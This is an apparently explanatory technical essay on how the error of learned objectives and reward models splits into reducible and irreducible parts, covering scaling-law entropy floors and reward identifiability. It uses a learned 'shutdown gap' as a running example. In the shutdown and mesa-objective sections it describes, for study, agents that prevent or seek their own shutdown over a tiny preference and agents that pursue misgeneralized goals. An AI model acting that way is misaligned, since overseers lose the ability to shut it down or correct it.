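# Reducible and irreducible error in learned objectives, and whether any of it can reach exactly zero

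## How the error of a learned objective is divided into parts

A learned objective is the scoring rule or goal that an AI system ends up with after training, which may differ from what its designers intended. Designers seldom write an objective as a formula, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Instead, they collect human judgments or examples of good performance, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters until its outputs fit this data. The resulting objective contains some error, which statisticians divide by cause: noise in the data, limits on what the chosen kind of model can represent, too few examples, and training that stops short of the best fit. More data reduces the error from having too few examples, but not the error from the model's limits.

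A small error is good enough for most uses, but some AI safety proposals need a learned quantity to equal one exact value. For those proposals, it matters whether each part of the error can reach zero.

### Reward models and implicit aims

A reward model is a network that takes in a piece of behavior, such as an answer to a question, and outputs a number for how good it is. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used one to train simulated robots and game-playing agents without a hand-written reward. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned to predict their choices by scoring each clip, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts an agent's behavior to collect more reward, trained the agent on those scores. About an hour of human time was enough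 to teach behaviors such as a backflip. Developers of language models later adopted the method. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they usually add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single score for a prompt and a response, then train another model to produce responses that score well. The learned objective here is a separate network, so anyone who has it can feed it an input and read off the score.

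An agent can also learn an aim without any scoring network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the base objective, which the training algorithm uses to select among possible systems, from the mesa-objective, which the trained system uses to select among possible outputs. Programmers specify the base objective, while the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good performance in training. A trained network may have no mesa-objective, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. When a mesa-objective does exist, training can fail to determine which one the system learns. For example, an agent might learn to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, and only a maze with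 blue doors and other red objects would distinguish them.

Researchers can measure such aims after training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one color and shape in a maze. They then put the agents in new mazes with two objects, recorded which object they reached first over 100 episodes, and fitted a score for each object. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though the training objective had not constrained choices between two objects. Values from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

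The statistical theory below applies directly to a reward model, which has a dataset of labeled comparisons, a loss that training minimizes, and a definite target, the judges' preferences. Nobody has collected labels for an agent's implicit aim. The training loss grades actions, and an agent with either of the two door-related aims can act perfectly in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points to limits on predicting an agent's decisions in new situations from its observed behavior, and defines goal misgeneralization as the case where an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Applying a theorem about reward models to a trained agent's aims therefore requires further argument.

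### Loss, risk and the Bayes predictor

Take a predictor f that maps an input x to a guess about an outcome y. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each guess, given the true outcome. The risk of f is its average loss on fresh data from a stated distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The Bayes predictor, written f\*, has the lowest risk of all possible functions. For each input x, it outputs the prediction with the smallest expected loss given x. Its risk R(f\*) is the Bayes error, which is usually above zero because the same x can occur with different values of y.

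*Excess Risk Decomposition* (Rosenberg, 2018) gives an example simple enough that every part of the error can be computed. Points are spread evenly over a square. On one side of the diagonal, a point is orange with probability 0.9 and otherwise blue, and on the other side the probabilities are reversed. The Bayes predictor guesses the more likely color on each side and is wrong 10% of the time, and no amount of data improves on that. It makes these errors even though it has the boundary exactly right, so a positive Bayes error does not by itself mean that anything is wrong with the learned function.

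For a reward model, x is a prompt with two responses and y is the judge's choice between them. The prediction is a probability, and the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge actually made. The Bayes predictor then gives, for every pair, the true chance that a judge prefers one response to the other. The Bayes error depends on how divided the judges are. (Under the name of entropy floor, the same quantity appears in scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's loss to its size and training data.)

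### The four parts

Excess risk is whatever risk a predictor has above the Bayes error. The older analysis split it in two. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third term for algorithms that stop before they find the best fit. Their set-up starts from the fact that training searches only a limited family F of functions, for instance networks of a given size. Let f_F be the function in F with the lowest risk, f_n the function in F that best fits the n training examples, and g_n the function that the algorithm actually returns. Then:

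R(g_n) = R(f\*) + [R(f_F) − R(f\*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(g_n) − R(f_n)]

The terms on the right-hand side are, from left to right, the Bayes error, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. Bottou and Bousquet average them over the random draw of the training set. The decomposition is algebraically trivial, since the intermediate quantities cancel, but it is useful because each term responds to a different resource.

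| Part | Where it comes from | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | Outcomes vary for identical inputs | Nothing, unless someone changes the problem with richer inputs or cleaner labels |
| Approximation error | The family F lacks the Bayes predictor | A larger family |
| Estimation error | The sample differs from the full distribution | More examples, or a smaller family |
| Optimization error | Training stops short of the best fit to the sample | More computing time, or a better algorithm |

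In Rosenberg's square, the family consists of decision trees, which cut the square with horizontal and vertical lines. A tree's depth is the number of cuts made in succession. The best tree of depth 1 has a risk of 0.3. At depths 2, 3 and 4 the best risk is 0.2, 0.15 and 0.125, and at depth 8 it is 0.102. The approximation error is this risk minus the Bayes error of 0.1, and it halves with each added level up to depth 4. It doesn't reach zero at any finite depth, because finitely many horizontal and vertical cuts can only make a staircase along a diagonal.

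Those figures describe the best possible trees. When Rosenberg fitted trees of depth 8 to 1,024 sample points, their risk was about 0.162, so estimation and optimization error together added roughly 0.06. With 8,192 points, they added about 0.02. Trees of depth 4 did better on the smaller sample, with a risk of 0.144, even though their approximation error is more than ten times that of the deeper trees. A larger family contains better functions, but they are harder to identify from a small sample.

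*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes approximation error as independent of data. For a reward model, this means that more comparisons cannot fix a network that is unable to express the right scores. More data does not reduce the Bayes error either. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) recommends judging models by excess risk alone, because noisy labels raise the total risk of even a perfect model.

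Optimization error can be negative, as Rosenberg points out. The algorithm's result never fits the sample better than the best fit does, but it may do better on new data. Eliminating optimization error may also be a waste. Bottou and Bousquet find that when computing time is the scarce resource, a rough optimization over many examples can beat an exact one over few.

### Three meanings of "reaches zero"

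The statement that an error goes to zero can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The weakest is zero in the limit. With enough data or a large enough model, the error falls below any given tolerance, but it may not reach zero with any finite amount of data or size of model. The approximation error of Rosenberg's trees behaves this way as depth grows, and so does the error in the average of many noisy measurements of a table's length.

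A learner can also be exactly right with high probability after finite data. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 90% of the time, and someone guesses whichever rate is closer to the observed share of heads. After 100 tosses, the guess almost certainly matches the coin's rate exactly. The chance of a wrong guess shrinks with more tosses but never reaches zero, because even a fair coin can land heads every time.

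Exactness with certainty leaves no chance of error. For example, if the true function is a straight line, two distinct noiseless points determine it completely. This result depends heavily on both the absence of noise and the assumption that the function is a line. Comparisons by human judges are rarely noiseless, and they rarely justify such an assumption.

Learning theory's best-known guarantee, "probably approximately correct," bounds the excess risk by some tolerance, with high probability. It does not guarantee that the excess risk is exactly zero. Even a function with zero excess risk can be wrong on inputs that never occur in the distribution, because risk is an average over that distribution.

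### The shutdown gap

Suppose a system will at some point face two outcomes, "shut down" and "continue," and its designers want it to value them equally. Let Δ be the score of "shut down" minus the score of "continue." The true gap, meaning the one the designers intend, is Δ = 0. The designers learn the gap from human comparisons, as they would any other part of a reward model, rather than setting it to zero by hand.

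The standard tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every option i has a strength p_i above zero, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). With scores r_i defined by p_i = exp(r_i), this becomes

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, so a gap of 0 gives a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Brown and Young fitted their agents' choices with the same formula. Adding a constant to every score changes no probability, so comparisons provide information about the gaps between scores, which are all the example needs, but not about their absolute level.

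Bradley-Terry is an assumption about judges, and real judges may violate it, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if the true preference probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form, minimizing the expected loss recovers them for the pairs that occur in the data. Otherwise, minimizing the loss gives the closest approximation of that form. With only two options, any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits the assumption, because it equals σ(Δ) for exactly one Δ.

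Now suppose n judges each compare "shut down" with "continue." Opinion is evenly split, so each judge independently picks either option with probability one half. Christiano and colleagues also let their raters call two clips equally good, and recorded that answer as an even split, but in this example each judge must pick one option. Training then fits the learned gap, D, to make the n answers as probable as possible.

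The Bayes error is log 2, or about 0.693 per comparison, because nobody can predict a fair coin. The approximation error is zero, because D = 0 is among the values that training may choose. Any remaining error comes from the other two parts, estimation and optimization. A learned gap of D has an excess risk of log cosh(D/2), which is close to D²/8 when D is small. With a gap of 0.1, the model's predicted chance of a judge preferring "shut down" would be 52.5%, but the loss would rise only from 0.6931 to 0.6944, which an engineer could easily miss.

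An error of this size would hardly matter in a reward model that ranks essays, but it may matter for shutdown, where the sign of the gap can count for more than its size. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can press their own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself. The theorem sets no minimum strength for the preference. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) considers agents with complete preferences, which roughly means that if they value two outcomes equally, any slight improvement to one makes them prefer it. Only exact equality guarantees that such an agent will neither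 resist shutdown nor seek it. Thornley calls this "a knife edge" and adds that we will rarely get it. A safety design that relied on the learned gap in such an agent would need D to be exactly 0, so even 0.001 would be too large.

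## The entropy floor in scaling laws, and what it is a floor of

In the shutdown example, the judges are evenly split, so the reward model's loss is at least 0.693 nats per comparison, even if the learned gap is exactly right. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and 0.693 nats equals one bit, the unit for base 2.) Language models have a similar limit, the constant E in scaling laws. Their loss levels off above zero however much their developers spend on training. This constant limits how well anyone can predict individual outcomes. It doesn't prove that a learned objective always stays somewhat wrong, because an objective can be exactly right without predicting those outcomes.

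### Cross-entropy as entropy plus divergence

Take one input x, such as a question with two possible answers. Write p(y) for the true probability of outcome y given x, and q(y) for the probability that the model assigns to it. When y occurs, the cross-entropy loss is −log q(y), which splits into two pieces:

−log q(y) = −log p(y) + log [p(y) / q(y)]

Averaging over outcomes, each weighted by its true probability, gives

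−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, written KL(p‖q). Averaging over inputs as well gives

expected loss = H(Y | X) + average KL(p‖q)

Here H(Y | X), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows the input.

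The model's probabilities appear only in the divergence, which cannot be negative. Because log t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, the negative of the divergence, Σ p log(q/p), is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is at most zero because probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when q = p for every outcome, so a model reaches the floor only by giving the true probabilities on every input that occurs. For cross-entropy, this floor is the Bayes error. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls the floor irreducible loss and the divergence reducible loss. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines reducible loss as the test loss minus E.

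### Disagreement raises the floor without blocking learning

The entropy of a two-way choice is highest when both outcomes are equally likely. A reward model with exactly the right gap on every question therefore has a higher loss on the evenly split shutdown question than on any more lopsided one.

But the even split also makes the gap easier to learn. Suppose judges prefer "shut down" with probability p = σ(Δ), where Δ is the true gap. A learned gap D close to Δ has a divergence of about p(1 − p)(D − Δ)²/2. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, so an error of a given size adds the most loss there and gives the strongest training signal for correcting it.

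| True gap | Judges who prefer "shut down" | Floor on the loss (nats) | Extra loss if the learned gap is off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.582 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.191 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.040 | 0.00003 |

The learned gap on the evenly split question is typically off by about 0.02 with 10,000 judges and about 0.002 with a million, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judges. The loss stays at about 0.693 in both cases.

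When the judges are unanimous, the floor is zero, but the loss can't reach it because no finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1. The gap keeps widening for as long as training runs, so its final size depends more on when training stopped than on the judges.

The floor also depends on the choice of loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) works through a simple case in which a learner estimates a table of probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs. The expected loss levels off at the entropy of the true distribution if the loss is cross-entropy, and at zero if it is the squared distance between the estimated and true probabilities. The estimates are the same in both cases, but cross-entropy has a floor above zero because it scores them against individual outcomes.

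A loss close to the floor does not guarantee a good objective either, because the divergence is an average over inputs. Suppose one comparison in a million concerns shutdown, and a model is perfect on everything else but has learned a shutdown gap of 3 where the true gap is 0. Each shutdown comparison then has about 0.86 nats of excess loss, but the average over all comparisons rises by less than a millionth of a nat, which no developer would notice.

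### The scaling law and its remaining terms

Developers of language models meet the entropy floor in pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Loss on new text falls smoothly as they add parameters and data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described the decline with a formula that researchers now call the Chinchilla law, after a model in the same paper:

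L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D here is the number of training tokens, no longer the learned gap. The other symbols are constants to be fitted. The constants published in 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, because other researchers later recovered the underlying losses from the paper and refitted them. The refit by Barkeshli and colleagues gives

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 477.82 / N^0.3473 + 2143.62 / D^0.3672

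A floor of 1.8172 nats per token equals the uncertainty of choosing among about six equally likely tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens, the size term is about 0.03 nats and the data term about 0.04. The predicted loss is then 1.89 nats, and the floor makes up 96% of it.

Shrinking the remaining 4% takes far more parameters and data. Cutting the size term tenfold takes 10^(1/0.3473), or roughly 760, times as many parameters, and each further tenfold cut takes another factor of 760. The data term needs about 530 times as many tokens for the same improvement. Under this formula, the reducible loss approaches zero as the model and dataset grow, but doesn't reach it at any finite size. However, the formula was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, and those runs could not have shown whether the size term keeps shrinking or stops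 at, say, 0.001.

The size term corresponds only loosely to approximation error, and the data term only loosely to estimation error. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that small models often fall short because training fails to find good parameters that exist. They suggest that the power law in model size might disappear if models of each size were trained with the best possible method. Some of the error that seems to come from limits on what a model can represent would then be optimization error.

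Zou and colleagues offer an explanation for the slow decline. They model a task as an infinite list of patterns whose frequencies fall off as a power of their rank, as word frequencies roughly do, and assume that a model learns the most common patterns first. A model of a given size learns the patterns down to some rank, and its reducible loss is the combined frequency of the rest. A larger model learns more of them, but because the list is infinite, some reducible loss always remains. If the list were finite, a large enough model could learn every pattern and bring this loss to zero.

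An experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues is evidence against rare patterns being the whole explanation. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links. At each step, the walker moves to a neighboring node chosen at random. Neither the graph nor the walks contain power laws, and everything the model could learn fits in a finite table of probabilities. The loss still followed a power law in both model size and data. Power laws fit better than the best exponential curves, with squared errors about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

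### How researchers estimate the floor

In the random walks, a node has about 13 neighbors on average and the walker picks among them evenly, so the entropy floor is roughly 2.6 nats per step. The floor for text can't be calculated this way, so researchers train models of several sizes, fit a curve to their losses, and take E to be the level at which the curve flattens out.

Barkeshli and colleagues raise the deeper problem that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition. Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, and nobody has a true generative model of language to supply one. The probabilities are also hard to estimate by counting, as one could with rolls of a die, because a particular sentence usually follows a particular thousand words only once. The floor is better defined for reward models. If designers draw judges at random from a stated pool, the chance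 that a judge prefers one answer has a definite value, and so does the floor.

Some earlier work left E out of the formula, which assumes a floor of zero. Barkeshli and colleagues tested the effect of leaving it out on six models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Without E, the fitted exponent for model size was little more than half its value with E, and the squared error of the fit was almost ten times larger. Near a floor, the total loss changes little even when the reducible part falls quickly. In the refitted law above, with unlimited data, going from a billion to a trillion parameters cuts the size term by a factor of eleven but lowers the total loss only from 2.17 to 1.85. A pure power law through those two totals would have an exponent of 0.02, although the size term falls with an exponent of 0.35.

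Subtracting E first and fitting the remainder does not solve the problem, because the result is very sensitive to errors in E, and a good estimate of E usually comes from the fit itself.

The two-variable formula also fits its own data poorly. Barkeshli and colleagues compared it with separate curves for each model size, each with its own floor and exponent. The separate curves had a mean squared error of 0.000078, compared with 0.000477 for the single formula. The improvement is unsurprising with so many more constants, but the exponent for data also varied considerably with model size, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, while the formula assumes a single value. The formula's error corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.02 nats. The two terms calculated above for a trillion-parameter model are hardly larger, so they are better read as orders of magnitude than as forecasts. The fitted constants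 also changed with the range of runs included, and the reported confidence intervals don't account for this.

Even a perfect fit could put E above the true entropy. If every network of some design misses the same regularity at every size, the loss levels off at the entropy plus the extra loss from missing it. E would then include some approximation error that no increase in size removes.

Some evidence suggests that this contamination is small. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports that, as training data grows, different classes of model converge on the same relation between loss and the length of the preceding text. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs for models that handle both images and text, one with a pretrained image-processing component and one without. Their loss curves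 on text nearly coincided as computing power increased. But designs that fail to learn the same patterns would also agree. The paper also relies on the assumption that E depends only on the data. It projects that the design without the pretrained component will catch up on image tasks at around 6 × 10²¹ computing operations. If the two designs had different floors, that point would move or not exist.

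### How close the best models are

Losses per token are hard to compare across models that divide text differently, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure loss per byte (roughly one character of English). For educational web text, with at most 512 bytes of preceding context, they extrapolate a floor of 0.593 bits per byte from publicly released models. The best open model they tested, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.682. If the extrapolation is right, about 7% of Kimi's loss is reducible.

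A second analysis in the same paper illustrates how uncertain such floors are. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the losses of five groups of models on web pages collected in August 2026, using one shared floor. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte. They then tried other floors, refitted the remaining constants each time, and kept every floor that fitted nearly as well. These ranged from 0.260 to 0.352, but they cut the range off at 0.334 because an existing model had already achieved that loss. Reducible loss could therefore make up anywhere from 0% to 22% of the best model's total loss on that text. The researchers call uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results.

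The leading laboratories don't know their floors either. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses and proposed using them to set shared limits on AI development. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that these were measured on a held-out collection of company code, and puts a recent milestone at about 0.76. Pachocki lists several difficulties, including, as quoted in Mint's *Explained*, that nobody knows the inherent entropy of the data. That makes the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 hard to interpret. It would be 71% of GPT-4's reducible loss if the floor were 0.70, but only 29% if the floor were 0.40.

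We cannot use a model's confidence to determine how much of its loss is irreducible. If a model is calibrated, so that its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, its average uncertainty equals its loss. But as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note, a model that ignores context and always predicts each token's overall frequency can also be perfectly calibrated. Its uncertainty includes both the entropy of the text and the extra loss from what it has failed to learn.

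Disagreement between models is more informative because it shows, without any estimate of E, that some loss is reducible. If several models trained in the same way give different probabilities for the same text, at most one of them can be exactly right. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged the predictions of three versions of a 9.7-billion-parameter model, trained from different random seeds. The three versions had a mean loss of 0.446 nats per byte and the averaged prediction had a loss of 0.435, so at least 0.011 nats per byte of the mean loss was reducible. The reducible part could be larger, because averaging does not remove errors that all three versions share.

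The disagreement shrank slowly as models grew, with exponents between about 0.08 and 0.20. Even at 0.20, a tenfold reduction takes 100,000 times as many parameters.

### What more context can remove

The floor H(Y | X) depends on what the input X includes. Adding further information C lowers the floor by the amount of information C provides about the outcome beyond what X already provides, which may be zero. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate a floor of 5.40 nats per token for artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from real web pages. For the real pages, with a model that sees up to 50 tokens, they estimate 3.18. These floors are equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among about 220 and about 24 equally likely tokens, respectively. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* treats the continuing decline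 with longer contexts as a measurable property of a body of text. A value of E is therefore specific to a dataset and context length and, when the loss is per token, to a tokenization.

Context cannot remove everything. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides the floor into two parts:

H(Y | X) = resolvable floor + subjective floor

The resolvable floor comes from facts that exist but are missing from the input, such as a patient's test results or the codebase a new function must fit into. The subjective floor comes from questions with no fixed answer, such as which of two poems is better. In Majumdar's framework, more parameters and more training data reduce neither floor, while added context reduces only the resolvable one. Arithmetic and formal proofs have neither floor. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only a resolvable floor, and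 creative writing has a subjective one.

Whether a task has an entropy floor depends on what counts as the outcome. Programs with different variable names or algorithms can meet the same specification, so the exact tokens of a correct program cannot be predicted with certainty and their entropy is positive. Majumdar counts fully specified coding as a task with no floor when the outcome is whether the program passes its tests.

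Majumdar's evidence comes from benchmarks on which the top models score nearly the same. Those scores are close to perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. This is consistent with a subjective floor in writing, but also with the models sharing a weakness at writing. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe these limits directly.

In the shutdown example, the two kinds of floor have different consequences. Suppose the judges are evenly split only because the question leaves out what the system is doing. Half the time it is idle, and 95% of judges would choose "shut down." The other half it is running a patient's ventilator, and 95% would choose "continue." Without that information, the floor is 0.693 and the best-fitting gap is 0. With it, the floor drops to 0.191, and the best-fitting gap is about +3 in one situation and −3 in the other. The added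 context therefore improves the predictions and changes the target. A gap of exactly zero was correct for the question the judges received, even though they don't value the outcomes equally in either situation.

Now suppose the judges know the situation and still split evenly, because half of them care more about human control and half care more about finishing the task. No further fact about the system would make them agree. Recording each judge's identity would lower the floor, since a model could learn who tends to choose what. Majumdar counts a user's known style preferences as resolvable in this way. But the judges would still disagree, and the designers would still have to choose a single gap for the system.

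## Errors that more data of the same kind cannot remove

If the judges know everything relevant and still split evenly, asking more judges measures the split more precisely but doesn't tell the designers which gap to choose. Two kinds of error remain even with unlimited data. Approximation error remains when the family of functions that training searches doesn't include the right one. An objective can also be unidentified, meaning that several objectives fit the data equally well and training may return any of them.

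### Close approximation and exact representation

The universal approximation theorems gave neural networks their reputation for being able to represent anything. In their usual form, these theorems guarantee that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance above zero, some large enough network stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the region, but they leave open whether any finite network has an error of exactly zero.

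A finite network can represent some functions with no error. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Two such units give the absolute value of x exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A finite ReLU network always computes a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, and for every such function there is a ReLU network that computes it. The function x² curves everywhere, so a finite number of linear pieces can only approximate it. On the interval from 0 to 1, the best fit with 10 equal pieces is off by at most 0.00125, and the best fit with 100 is off by at most 0.0000125.

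Whether a network can produce an exact value can depend on the type of unit it uses. Suppose designers want the shutdown gap to be exactly zero whenever some measured quantity t is at most 1, and to grow as t rises above 1. A single unit, ReLU(t − 1), does this, but a network of tanh units cannot, because the functions it computes are analytic, and an analytic function that is zero throughout any interval is zero everywhere.

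### Why a softmax never gives a probability of zero

A language model chooses its next token with a softmax, which turns a score z_i for each token into a probability:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A softmax computes each token's probability from the exponential of its score. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every token has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A token that scores 20 below another is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times as likely, and one that scores 50 below is about 2 × 10⁻²² times as likely. The rule "never output this token" requires a probability of exactly zero, which no finite weights can produce. There is also no best approximation to the rule, because other finite weights can always bring the probability closer to zero. Developers who need exactly zero have to impose it outside the learned weights, for example with a mask.

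Reinforcement learning on a reward model has the same limit when it includes the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the best policy for a reward r and a penalty of strength β:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any response that the reference model could produce keeps a positive probability, whatever finite score it gets. With β = 0.1, lowering a response's score by 2 divides its odds relative to any other response by about 500 million.

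In reward models, unanimous judges cause the same difficulty, since no finite gap between scores predicts them perfectly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty on large scores, (λ/2) times the sum of their squares, which guarantees a unique best fit. But the penalty introduces its own error. With two options and λ = 0.01, unanimous judges produce a gap of about 3.9, so the model predicts 98% agreement however many judges answer.

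### When one score per response cannot fit the judges

A reward model gives each response its own score, which limits the preferences it can express. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores can reproduce the judges' preferences only if the odds of preferring response y to response y′ equal h(y)/h(y′), where h assigns each response a positive number. The odds of preferring A to C must then equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C.

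If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 70%, a model that gives each response a single score cannot reproduce their preferences. Its best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which puts its loss 0.082 nats per comparison above the Bayes error. A larger network doesn't help if it still scores responses one at a time. A network that reads both responses together and outputs a preference probability could fit the cycle, but it would not give each response a single score for another model to maximize.

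*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that when judges with different preferences each follow a Bradley-Terry model, generally no single Bradley-Terry model can represent their combined preferences. Suppose half the judges score A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. Together they prefer A to B 69% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.80, and the gap between B and C is the same. A single model would therefore need a gap of 1.60 between A and C, but the judges' choices correspond to a gap of 1.05.

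Developers can avoid the problem by constructing the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that if a "good" process generates the winning responses and a "bad" process independently generates the losing ones, a score always exists that fits the data. That score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the good process is than the bad one to produce a response. The fit can be perfect even if no judge expressed a preference. If the good process also writes longer answers, the exactly correct score rewards length.

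### The free constant in a reward model

Even when the Bradley-Terry form holds, comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding any constant c(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x does not change their comparison probabilities, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

The constant c(x) is harmless if the scores are only used to choose among responses to the same prompt. In the formula for the best policy above, it multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so it cancels. It matters when someone compares scores across prompts. For example, a developer might send every answer that scores below zero to a human reviewer, or average the scores over many prompts to track quality. Both results depend on c(x), which the comparison data doesn't determine.

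The same freedom appears whenever the comparisons fall into separate groups. Suppose judges compare ways of shutting down with one another and ways of continuing with one another, but never a shutdown with a continuation. The data would determine every gap within each group, but the shutdown gap could still take any value. Even unlimited data of this kind would not narrow the range, and a model with the wrong shutdown gap could still predict every comparison in the data as well as possible.

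### What different kinds of data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this kind of ambiguity for agents that act over many steps. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action and arrives in state s′, and a reward function assigns a number to that step. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ.

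Two changes to the reward are especially hard to detect. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step. The additions cancel along a complete trajectory, except for −Φ of the starting state, so they never affect which actions are best. Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either result has the same expected value as 101 for heads and −99 for tails.

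| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Everything except which actions are optimal |
| Behavior with random errors of a known form | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ for all starting states, and rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible steps |
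| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least the scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything but their order and signs; also rewards of impossible steps |

"Noisy" here means that judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known amount of noise. A perfect judge reveals only the order of the options, but a noisy judge also reveals how much better they think one option is by how often they prefer it. Comparisons of fragments also determine the constant, since they include comparisons with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero by definition. Skalse and colleagues warn that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, which real judges are unlikely to match.

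Much of the ambiguity is harmless if the only aim is to find the best behavior in the environment that produced the data. Noiseless comparisons are an exception. A judge who ranks three outcomes without error might value them at 0, 1 and 10, or at 0, 1 and 1.5. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is better than a guarantee of the middle one in the first case, but worse in the second.

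Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can cause serious errors in another. If the coin in the example above starts landing heads 60% of the time, the action's expected reward is still 1 under the rewards 1 and 1, but it is 21 under the rewards 101 and −99. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for learning from demonstrations. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, one can choose any expected rewards for the actions, and some reward function that fits the old data perfectly will produce them. The theorem requires that rewards be allowed to depend on the resulting state. It shows that bad reward functions can fit the data, but not that training tends to find them.

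### Separating goals from irrationality

These results assume that the form of people's mistakes is known. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the person's goals into behavior and includes every bias. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

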